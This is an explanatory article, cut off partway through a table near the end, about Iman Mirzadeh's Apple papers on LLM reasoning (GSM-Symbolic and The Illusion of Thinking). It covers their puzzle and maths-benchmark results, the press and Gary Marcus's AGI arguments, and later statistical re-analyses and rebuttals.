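# Iman Mirzadeh's papers in the debate over LLM reasoning and AGI timelines

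## What did Mirzadeh's two papers test, and what did the authors conclude?

Iman Mirzadeh is a senior machine learning researcher at Apple. He joined the company in May 2023 after a doctorate in computer science at Washington State University. He is the first author of one widely debated paper on whether language models can reason, and joint first author of another.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, released in October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote school maths problems with new names, numbers and clauses, and measured how much the scores of 25 models changed. Mirzadeh's co-authors were Keivan Alizadeh, Oncel Tuzel, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar of Apple, and Hooman Shahrokhi of Washington State University, who worked on the paper as an Apple intern. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, released in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave newer models four logic puzzles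 and made the puzzles longer until the models failed. Parshin Shojaee, also an intern, shared first authorship with Mirzadeh. The other co-authors were Alizadeh, Bengio and Farajtabar, who had worked on the first paper, and Maxwell Horton. On his CV, Mirzadeh lists both as 2025 conference papers, the first at ICLR and the second at NeurIPS, two of the main venues in machine learning.

Both papers are relevant to whether large language models are on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

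### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. It writes its answer to a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Any intermediate steps it writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Most LLMs will write a short one if the prompt asks for it.

A reasoning model is an LLM with further training, largely by trial and reward, that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, it tries approaches, checks them and sometimes backtracks. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 are examples. The Apple authors call these models large reasoning models, or LRMs. Long chains of thought take computing time, so whoever runs the model sets a token budget, the maximum amount of text it may produce for one answer.

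Data contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, which makes its score too high. This can happen because developers train LLMs on text from the web, where the questions in public tests also appear. A related idea is pattern matching, which the authors define as reproducing solution steps that resemble training examples, as opposed to applying rules to a new case. Pattern matching goes further than recalling a particular answer, since a model can match a fairly abstract pattern of steps, but the authors don't consider it reasoning.

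### GSM-Symbolic: one problem, fifty versions

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school maths word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its test portion has 1,319 questions, and by late 2024 the best models answered about 95% of them correctly. That figure was hard to interpret because the questions had been public since 2021, and because a single score on a fixed list doesn't show how a model would do on slightly altered versions of the same problems.

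Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore turned 100 test questions into templates. For example, if Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, the template replaces "Oliver" with a slot for any name, 44 with *x* and 58 with *y*, and the answer becomes *x* + *y* + 2*x*. An annotator gave each variable a range and added conditions where needed, such as requiring one number to divide another so that the answer is whole. Software then checked that the original numbers met the conditions and produced the original answer. The team reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and, after running the models, rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

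The team generated 50 versions of each of the 100 templates, or 5,000 questions in all. These were in effect 50 exams, each containing the same 100 problems with different names and numbers. The 25 models were mostly open ones of modest size (2 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), plus four from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. The team removed chance from the answers by making the models always choose the most probable next token, except for the two o1 models, where OpenAI's interface did not allow it.

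The models' scores varied across the 50 exams, although a solver who understands the method should get about the same mark on every one. The gap between the best and worst exams was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names shifted the scores somewhat, while changing the numbers shifted them more and lowered the average.

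For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was also above the centre of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. If the originals were just another version, their scores should fall above and below the centre about equally often. The authors suggest contamination as one explanation, though they concede that the drop is not statistically significant on the assumptions that some critics prefer. The count of 25 is probably slightly too high, because several base models in the full results have the same scores, to the decimal, as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which suggests that one set of runs was used for both.

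The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, a drop the authors call negligible.

The templates produce somewhat more three-digit answers than GSM8K does, but arithmetic errors have too small an effect to account for a loss of eight points. The team checked the individual calculations in responses from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions.

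### Longer problems

Next the authors made the problems harder by adding clauses. One problem concerns a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $6 + $25 = $31. Another clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. A further clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18. Each step is easy, but every added clause means more steps to keep in order.

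Small models did much worse on the longer problems. Phi-3-mini averaged 80.7% on the standard versions, 63.4% with one added clause and 37.5% with two. The authors note that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, which they consider consistent with pattern matching. GPT-4o lost about seven points over the same range. The reasoning model o1-preview showed no overall drop (92.7%, then 95.4%, then 94.0%), which is hard to reconcile with the main text's remark that the trend is very consistent across all models. In the appendix, the authors acknowledge o1-preview's strong results at every level.

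They also tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning Phi-3.5 (training it further) on 10,000 examples with one added clause. The model got slightly better at such problems and worse at problems with two added clauses. The authors conclude that more training data is unlikely to improve reasoning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model.

### The kiwi problem

The best-known part of the paper is GSM-NoOp, where "no-op" stands for "no operation". Here the team added a statement that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer. The kiwi problem became:

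- Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday.
- On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average.
- How many kiwis does Oliver have?

The small kiwis still count, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones from Sunday's 88 and answered 44 + 58 + 83 = 185. In another example, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices, and the problem includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly deducted the 10% and answered $261.90. The authors suspect that the training data contained many problems where similar phrases did require a subtraction or a percentage, so the models turn such phrases into operations even when they are irrelevant.

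Every model's accuracy fell on GSM-NoOp, including those that had performed well with new numbers and longer problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | GSM8K, full test | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause (NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
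| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 85.3 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 76.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

o1-preview scored 17.5 percentage points lower than on the full GSM8K test, GPT-4o scored 32.1 points lower, and Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, at 65.7 points. The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract refers to Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points.

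In a follow-up that is important for their case, the authors gave models eight worked examples of the same problem, with different numbers and without the distracting clause, and then asked the version with the clause. The examples should have helped a model that only needed to see which steps mattered, but performance hardly changed for the main models in this experiment. A few models that were weaker on GSM8K did much better with the examples. The authors call this improvement notable but do not explain it.

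### The Illusion of Thinking: from word problems to puzzles

By early 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all released reasoning models, the kind that had done best on GSM-NoOp. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know what the long chain of thought added. They began with competition maths, where contamination was again a problem. On AIME, an American competition for school students, reasoning models beat ordinary ones by more on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The newer questions may have been harder and needed more thought. But human contestants scored higher in 2025, so the gap could equally have widened because the ordinary models had seen the 2024 questions in training but not the 2025 ones.

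Puzzles offered a way out, because a researcher can make a puzzle longer without changing its rules, and a program can check every move. The team used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The solver moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between the colours. They must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
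- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target order and can move only the top block of a stack.

Tower of Hanoi's shortest solution grows fastest as the puzzle gets larger. To move the largest of *N* disks, the solver must first move the other *N* − 1 out of the way, then move them back on top afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Checker Jumping with *N* checkers of each colour takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, and the solutions to the other two puzzles grow more slowly still.

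The team's main comparison used pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI does not show users o3-mini's chain of thought, so the team could measure its accuracy, token counts and the first wrong move in an answer, but could not study its reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt had to list every move, and a single illegal move made it a failure. The solution did not have to be the shortest, at least in Tower of Hanoi.

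### Three regimes and a collapse

The authors describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point later, on larger puzzles. This pattern held even when the team gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which allowed the ordinary model many short attempts for each long attempt by the reasoning model.

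The authors call the fall to near-zero accuracy "accuracy collapse", and it came at a different size for each model and puzzle. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) and failed from about eight disks (255 moves). In River Crossing it failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake around the fourth move. Solution length alone cannot explain this difference. The authors suggest that models have seen few large River Crossing problems because these are rare on the web. They add that a problem's difficulty for an LLM may depend more on the model's training data than on the mathematics of the problem.

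Thinking effort, measured in tokens, rose as the puzzles grew, then fell close to the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of budget left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. The authors interpret it as a limit on how far extra thinking can scale. The token counts are not enough to determine why a model stops early, and a model that cuts short a hopeless or very tedious task would produce the same curve.

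The team also used software to check each solution that Claude tried in its chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the right answer late, after many wrong ones. On puzzles beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed, its chains of thought contained no right answers.

In the most surprising test, the authors put an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The later, revised version of the paper adds a similar result for Checker Jumping. That result is weaker evidence because the Checker Jumping algorithm is a trial-and-error search, so a model that follows it faithfully still has to explore dead ends, whereas the Hanoi algorithm specifies every move.

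### From scores to claims about reasoning

The results above are scores, token counts and the position of the first wrong move. The papers became famous for claims about what happens inside the models, which no score measures directly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which rules out repeating steps seen before. If a model solves a problem and then fails the same problem with new numbers, that is evidence that it relied on something other than the logic, but it doesn't show what. In the abstract, the authors only hypothesize that current LLMs are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", and in the conclusion they write that the reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". They are less guarded when they say that GSM-NoOp exposes a critical flaw in the ability to understand mathematical concepts. A student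 who subtracts the small kiwis might have misunderstood addition, or might assume that a teacher mentioned them for a reason.

*The Illusion of Thinking* also varies in how carefully it words its claims. It reports that accuracy fell to zero on these puzzles, which is an observation. It also states without a hedge that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", which is an inference from four puzzles. Its broadest claim, that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", is hedged. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, and that for most experiments they had access to the models only through the developers' interfaces and could not examine their internal workings. The title has no hedge, and many more people read a title than a limitations section.

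### Mirzadeh's own view

Between the two papers, Mirzadeh explained his position at length on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI research. His CV dates the conversation to December 2024, and Metacast's *GSMSymbolic paper* (2025) lists the episode under 19 March 2025.

Mirzadeh starts by distinguishing intelligence from achievement. A benchmark score is an achievement. It measures what a system can do now, but gives very little evidence of how the system got there or what it would do with something new. His main example is chess. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the game, discovered strategies that no human had played, but it can't apply what it learned outside chess. Human players draw general principles from the game, such as "control the centre", and can apply them in quite different fields. Mirzadeh thinks current AI lacks this capacity for abstraction because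 of how it is built. An LLM learns by reducing the gap between its predictions and its training text, and he argues that it therefore cannot reason beyond what that text contains. He thinks genuine reasoning might need a fundamentally different kind of system. He also thinks real learning requires agency, the ability to act on the world and learn from the result.

Mirzadeh proposes measuring the slope instead, meaning how fast a system learns new things, whatever its current score. The idea fits his dissertation, which was about networks that forget old tasks when they learn new ones. But both of his papers score finished models at one moment, so by his own standard they test achievement rather than the slope. The closest either comes to measuring the slope is the small experiment in which Phi-3.5 was trained on longer problems.

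Mirzadeh does not appear to have published a predicted date for AGI. The two papers, his CV, his homepage and the published outline of the interview don't give one. He comes closest in the last paragraph of *GSM-Symbolic*, where he and his colleagues call formal reasoning a critical challenge on the way to systems with "human-like cognitive abilities or general intelligence", but don't say how long it might take to meet.

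## How did the papers become an argument against near-term AGI and a story about Apple?

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and *GSM-Symbolic* followed about a month later. Some reporters took the paper as an answer to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* presented the two companies as holding opposite positions. OpenAI had placed o1 on the second level of its scale for AI systems, the level for systems that reason, with agents to follow on the third. Apple's researchers had found that even o1-preview did worse when problems contained an irrelevant clause.

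Much of the coverage drew on an X thread by Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's senior author, that was more definite than the paper's hedged abstract. He wrote that more data, parameters and computing power would produce better pattern matchers but "not necessarily better reasoners". He also asked whether scaling could fundamentally solve the problem, and answered "We don't think so!" This claim matters most for AGI because the leading AI companies were relying on scaling, but the paper's experiments hardly tested it. Most of the 25 models were small, and the strongest ones lost the least accuracy, which is some evidence against his claim.

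Headline writers went further. The headline of Slashdot's *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists* (2024) said the study "proves" LLMs have no ability to reason. The Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* (2024) added "and possibly never will". The column also said that more than 20 models consistently got the kiwi problem wrong, but the paper prints wrong answers to it from only two, and o1-preview got most of the questions with irrelevant clauses right.

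The column quoted Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has criticised neural networks since 1998. Marcus had already written about the paper in October, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (2024), which grouped its findings with other failures: o1 did worse as planning problems grew, models made more mistakes as multiplication problems got longer, and they broke the rules of chess. He concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on such models. He proposed neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit variables and rules of ordinary computer programs.

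### June 2025

The second paper reached a much larger audience. It appeared days before Apple's annual developer conference, WWDC, which opened on 9 June 2025. VentureBeat quoted a widely shared post in which Ruben Hassid, who runs an AI writing tool, said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models don't reason at all. The venture capitalist Josh Wolfe wrote that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" LLM reasoning.

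Marcus responded with an essay, *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025). More than 150,000 people read it, the most in his newsletter's history, and the Guardian published an adaptation, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* (2025).

Both versions quote a direct message from Mirzadeh. In the essay, he says that the team gave the models the solution algorithm and it didn't help. He concludes from what the team saw in the models' chains of thought that "their process is not logical and intelligent". He also says he is not arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits and humans don't. The Guardian version replaces that disclaimer with an ellipsis.

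Mirzadeh's verdict is blunter than anything in the paper's conclusion. It also assumes that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. In the same essay, Marcus praises research by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University that found it doesn't always do so. If Kambhampati is right, how muddled or tidy a chain of thought looks is weak evidence of how logical the model's process was.

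### Marcus's argument

Marcus makes his case in several essays and doesn't number the steps. Put in order, the argument is:

1. Leading models fail on puzzles that a simple program can solve.
2. The failure comes from the design of LLMs, so it will not disappear with the next generation.
3. AGI needs the missing skill, which is carrying out a procedure reliably on cases unlike the training examples.
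4. Scaling LLMs is therefore not a direct route to AGI.

The papers are good evidence that models failed on such puzzles, at least the models available in early 2025. Marcus compares the models with conventional programs, noting that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, solved the Tower of Hanoi by computer in 1957 and that first-year students now write programs that do it.

The papers offer much less support for the claim about design. Reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all collapsed in much the same way, but this could be due to either their design or their similar training, and a study of models from one period can't separate the two. Reasoning models also handled larger puzzles than ordinary models did before failing. Shojaee and colleagues describe this as delaying the same fundamental limit, but an optimist could say that the limit had moved and might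 move again.

Marcus fills the gap with an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In the Guardian, he describes training an early network on a simple equation using only even numbers. The network could handle new even numbers but not odd ones. He thinks today's LLMs have the same weakness on a larger scale. The puzzle results fit that view, though the models tested are vastly larger than his network and learn from far more varied data.

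The claim about what AGI needs comes from Marcus. Neither paper defines AGI or says that a system must solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi to count as AGI. Marcus wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and says he would not entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that can't do arithmetic.

His conclusion is narrower than the title "A knockout blow" suggests. He says that LLMs are not a *direct* route to AGI, that other forms of deep learning may still thrive, and that LLMs will have uses for at least the next decade. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* (2025), he writes that the results cast doubt on whether LLMs "on their own" could ever achieve AGI. An argument against *near-term* AGI also needs the premise that whatever LLMs lack will take a long time to invent or add, which these essays don't argue for.

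### Replies, and Marcus's answers

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), Marcus answered the objections he had seen most often. Some critics complained that an intern had written the paper. He replied that the intern, Shojaee, led the work jointly with Mirzadeh, that four of the six authors have doctorates, and that what matters is the quality of the work. Others objected that the solutions were too long for the models to write out. He replied that the models already failed at eight disks, where the solution was well within their output limits. Three other replies bear more directly on AGI.

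Another objection is that people fail at these puzzles too. Marcus raised it himself in his first essay and called it a weakness in the paper's argument, since many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. VentureBeat's reporter noted that the Apple team had not tested any humans and asked the team how it knew that people's accuracy didn't drop in the same way, but had received no answer when the article appeared. Marcus's answer is that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without error, so a machine should not get credit for failing where people fail. That is a reasonable demand on a product, but whether it works as an argument about AGI depends on his definition. A system that loses track after 100 moves could still qualify if AGI means matching people, but not if it means combining human flexibility with a calculator's reliability.

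**Models can write code that solves the puzzles.** Marcus agrees that they sometimes can, and calls this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", since code is symbolic. He compares the Apple test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher could get the answer from software, but wants to know whether the students understand the method. He adds that code retrieved from memory helps little with a new problem.

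The exam comparison is a good defence of the experiment, which was designed to test what the models could do unaided. It is less useful for predicting AGI, because AI companies can let their models run code. If an LLM with a code interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, part of what Marcus says is missing was already available in 2025. Marcus responds that the combination has to work reliably across many kinds of problem, and that nobody had achieved this yet. So the disagreement is partly about how well LLMs use tools, which the Apple papers did not test.

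Marcus agrees that bigger models sometimes do better, but he objects that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that succeeds with six disks and fails with eight gives a false impression of mastery, so users have to test everything. This is a strong point about trust, but it doesn't show that scaling stops working. If each larger model can solve larger puzzles, it becomes harder to blame the models' design for the failures.

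Others told Marcus the finding was not new. He agreed, and asked why, then, anyone thought these models were "the royal road to AGI".

### Critics who did not defend the road to AGI

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog about LLMs, quoted that question and said it was where he and Marcus disagreed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) wrote that he didn't care whether LLMs led to AGI, only whether they were useful once people understood their limits. He already found them useful, and he found reasoning models even more interesting when combined with tools. He thought the paper had received "way more attention than it warranted", largely because its title appealed to people who already considered LLMs overhyped. Willison says he only skimmed the paper, so his post is better evidence about the reaction than about the experiments. Marcus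 replied that the usefulness of LLMs was no reason to leave claims of imminent AGI unchallenged.

In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025) accepts Marcus's conclusion but rejects the evidence for it. He doesn't believe that language models are on the path to superintelligence, but he thinks the puzzles are a poor test of reasoning, partly because developers train reasoning models on maths and code rather than puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm also appears many times in the training data, so he wasn't surprised that putting it in the prompt made little difference.

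Goedecke also ran some of the paper's prompts on DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model worked out that the solution took 1,023 moves, wrote that listing them all by hand was impossible, and looked for a shortcut. He concludes that beyond eight or nine disks, the puzzle stops testing whether the model can work through the steps and starts testing whether it can find a way to avoid them. This would also explain the drop in thinking effort. He also argues that even if there is a real limit, someone who can reason for ten steps but not eleven is still reasoning.

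He looked at the chains of thought of only one model and says he would change his mind if others behaved differently. He also added a note to the post acknowledging the best objection he had received, that he had concentrated on Tower of Hanoi. A reluctance to write out 1,000 moves can't explain Claude's failure at River Crossing, which takes far fewer moves.

A third response was that Marcus had refuted something few people believed. In *Reasoning About the Reasoning of Reasoning Models*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that almost everyone, including Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, already expected AGI to need a few more breakthroughs. The dispute seemed largely semantic to him, because companies used a human word, "reasoning", for something a machine does differently. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) reported that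 Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School said people were vastly overstating the conclusions, and that he likened the reaction to earlier predictions of an AI collapse that had not come true.

### Apple as laggard, Apple as debunker

Both papers got extra attention because their authors worked at Apple. In November 2024, the Los Angeles Times pointed out that Apple had just released a set of AI features for the iPhone. The first paper's findings seemed more credible because they were bad news about AI from a company that was selling it. By June 2025, Apple had fallen behind in AI, and the affiliation made people suspicious of the second paper.

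The suspicion had some basis in Apple's position. The company had announced Apple Intelligence at WWDC in 2024, and a year later many of the features had not reached users. In *Apple throws shade, not code, as it falls behind in AI*, a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished on 10 June 2025, Dave Lee wrote that Apple had quietly stopped running advertisements suggesting the features were imminent. Since Apple couldn't speed up, he argued, it "might as well take a shot at slowing others down". Lee allowed that the timing could be a coincidence and that Apple might turn out to be right. Siegler called the timing "fairly convenient", but said he wasn't questioning whether the work was legitimate. A reader commenting on MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) asked, "Sour grapes?" The blog Tao of Mac (2025) dismissed the idea as a conspiracy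 theory.

Other outlets presented Apple as an honest sceptic. EMARKETER's *WWDC 2025* (2025) reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, had confirmed further delays to Siri. It called the paper "a warning" and Apple's most relevant AI move. The Daily Upside's *Apple Still Won't Ride the AI Hype Train* treated the paper as a sign of how "Apple feels" about AI's potential. Several reports also misdescribed the tests. EMARKETER named GPT-4o and Gemini among the models in question, and Lee wrote that the team had examined Google's work, but the puzzle experiments included neither GPT-4o nor any Google model.

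Even if Apple had wanted to embarrass its rivals, that would not have changed the data, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. It could have affected which tests the researchers chose, which results they published and what they titled their papers. Outsiders therefore have good reason to repeat the work, and they can, because the puzzles are standard and the GSM-Symbolic templates are public.

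The timing is also weak evidence of a motive. Four of the six authors had published a similar critique eight months earlier, when no WWDC was near. NeurIPS, which accepted the second paper, takes submissions in May, and researchers often post their papers online soon afterwards, so early June is an ordinary time for a paper to appear.

The two papers are also part of a longer line of research. In 2025 Apple held a two-day workshop on reasoning and planning, which Mirzadeh helped to organise and where he gave a talk. Apple's summary of the workshop lists both papers among more than two dozen publications, many of which try to make models better at reasoning or at acting as agents. Bengio co-authored one that trains LLMs to think more abstractly. This summary is Apple's own, and a company could do serious research and still welcome a rival's embarrassment. But Apple's work on improving reasoning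 models makes a campaign to discredit them seem less likely.

Casting Apple as a debunker also mistakes a paper by six researchers for company policy. Apple gave outside developers access to its on-device language model at the same WWDC, and has continued to build products on LLMs. The market research firm IDC (2026) described the Siri that Apple showed at WWDC 2026 as rebuilt from the ground up. Simon (2026) reported in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple says the larger of its two on-device models is "custom-built in collaboration with Google", one of the companies it was supposedly trying to slow down. Apple's guide for developers does advise against using its on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning, but that looks like ordinary caution about a small model. It uses at most 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time, and it came last of the four models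 that Simon tried on a set of maths problems.

Apple has said little in public about the dispute, and it did not make its researchers available to Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In that article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. OpenAI sells reasoning models, so anyone who discounts the Apple papers because of Apple's interests has the same reason to discount his remark. Running the puzzles again on newer models could test both his claim and the papers' claims, and Bubeck said that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

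## Do the results show limits of the models or flaws in the tests?

Researchers outside Apple began checking the first paper within weeks. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) asked how much of the GSM-Symbolic result could be due to chance.

### How far apart should fifty scores be?

A model's scores on the 50 exams would vary by chance even if the exams were equally hard, although Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the spread was a bad sign. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error on a 100-question exam (the typical distance between one score and the long-run average) is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 scores usually lie about 4.5 standard errors apart, so chance alone produces a gap of roughly 13 points. For a model that averages 80%, the gap is about 18 points.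 The paper's gaps of about 12 and 15 points are smaller than chance alone would usually produce for the models concerned.

They are smaller because the calculation treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always solves 80 of 100 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 20 still averages 90%, but only those 20 add to the spread, so the gap shrinks to about 10 points. Ivanova and colleagues suspected something similar but could not check it without Apple's results for individual questions.

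The spread does show that the models solved some versions of a problem and failed others. Mirzadeh and colleagues count this against the models, while Ivanova and colleagues reply that people do the same when they make arithmetic mistakes. Ivanova's team gave two of the smaller models plain addition problems, and accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Scores also spread out more when Mirzadeh's team added clauses, which Ivanova's team attributes to chance variation. This variation is largest for a model that gets half its answers right, so if a model's accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, its scores will vary more, whatever caused the fall.

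### Which models really did worse?

The evidence for a drop in average accuracy is stronger, but only for some models. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear difference. When they pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

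They also noticed that the new questions could be harder. In the paper's example template, one number is 62 in the original question but between 100 and 500 in the new versions, so the template can't reproduce the original. They estimated that arithmetic errors caused by the larger numbers in this template would alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, compared with its overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B the estimate was only 0.8 points, and one template can't represent all 100.

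Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that gives each of the 100 problems its own difficulty, which suits the data better than treating every answer as independent. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions generally contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

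They then reworded the worked examples in the prompt, or asked for a short program instead of a written solution, to find out why the eight models had trouble. The causes varied:

- Phi-2 mostly struggled with arithmetic, and its problem disappeared when a program did the sums.
- Gemma-2B did better when the examples listed the quantities before solving, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
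- Llama3-8B often returned no answer at all when the format was unfamiliar.
- For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the team could find was that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data.

So the re-analysis supports the Apple team's explanation for two models. Even for those two, Długosz and colleagues can't rule out that the models are just very sensitive to how a prompt is worded.

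With only 100 original questions, a real drop of three or four points could easily go undetected, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't mean that a model was unaffected. Długosz and colleagues tested no model above 30 billion parameters, and none newer than those in the original study. Their work does rule out the claim that new names and numbers expose the same weakness in all LLMs.

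### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

These criticisms don't explain the GSM-NoOp results, where the drops were far too large to be chance. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in every model and called these the paper's most interesting results. Długosz and colleagues did not examine GSM-NoOp.

An independent rerun in 2026 examined the distracting clauses in GSM-NoOp. Apple had never released the questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, which gave them 945 usable questions. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these and found a drop in accuracy similar to the original one.

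Next, GPT-5.5 judged whether a sensible reader might think each clause mattered. It rejected a clause that changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could change the total. It accepted one that mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem where the customer bought fewer. Only 117 of the 945 clauses passed. On the questions containing those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which the team could not distinguish from no loss.

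This is good evidence that ambiguous wording can cause a large drop in strong models' scores. It doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the drop in Apple's test, because nobody outside Apple can check the original clauses. Language models also wrote and judged the new clauses, and Claude Opus 4.6 took a test that it had written. Opus was also the second judge, and it often disagreed with the first, GPT-5.5. Opus would have kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The drop disappeared whichever judge was used, but both may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, whereas Apple's test was about clauses that look relevant.

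The 117 questions are enough to rule out a loss of 30 points, but not a loss of three or four. The rerun included only one of the 25 models in the original study, GPT-4o. The much larger drops in small models such as Phi-3-mini may have had a different cause.

### A joke with real objections

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, is the best-known rebuttal of the second paper and appeared within days of it. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. In a later account, quoted in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen said that the rebuttal was meant as "obvious satire" but many people took it seriously, and that a researcher had said conference submissions of about that quality were common.

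Some of the objections are sound, however. The main one is that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. The Apple prompt asks for the complete list of moves in both the chain of thought and the final answer, so a model that follows it writes the list at least twice. The table shows how many tokens this takes, and the chance of getting every move right if each move has the same small risk of error.

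| Disks | Moves | Tokens for two lists | No errors, at 99% per move | No errors, at 99.9% per move |
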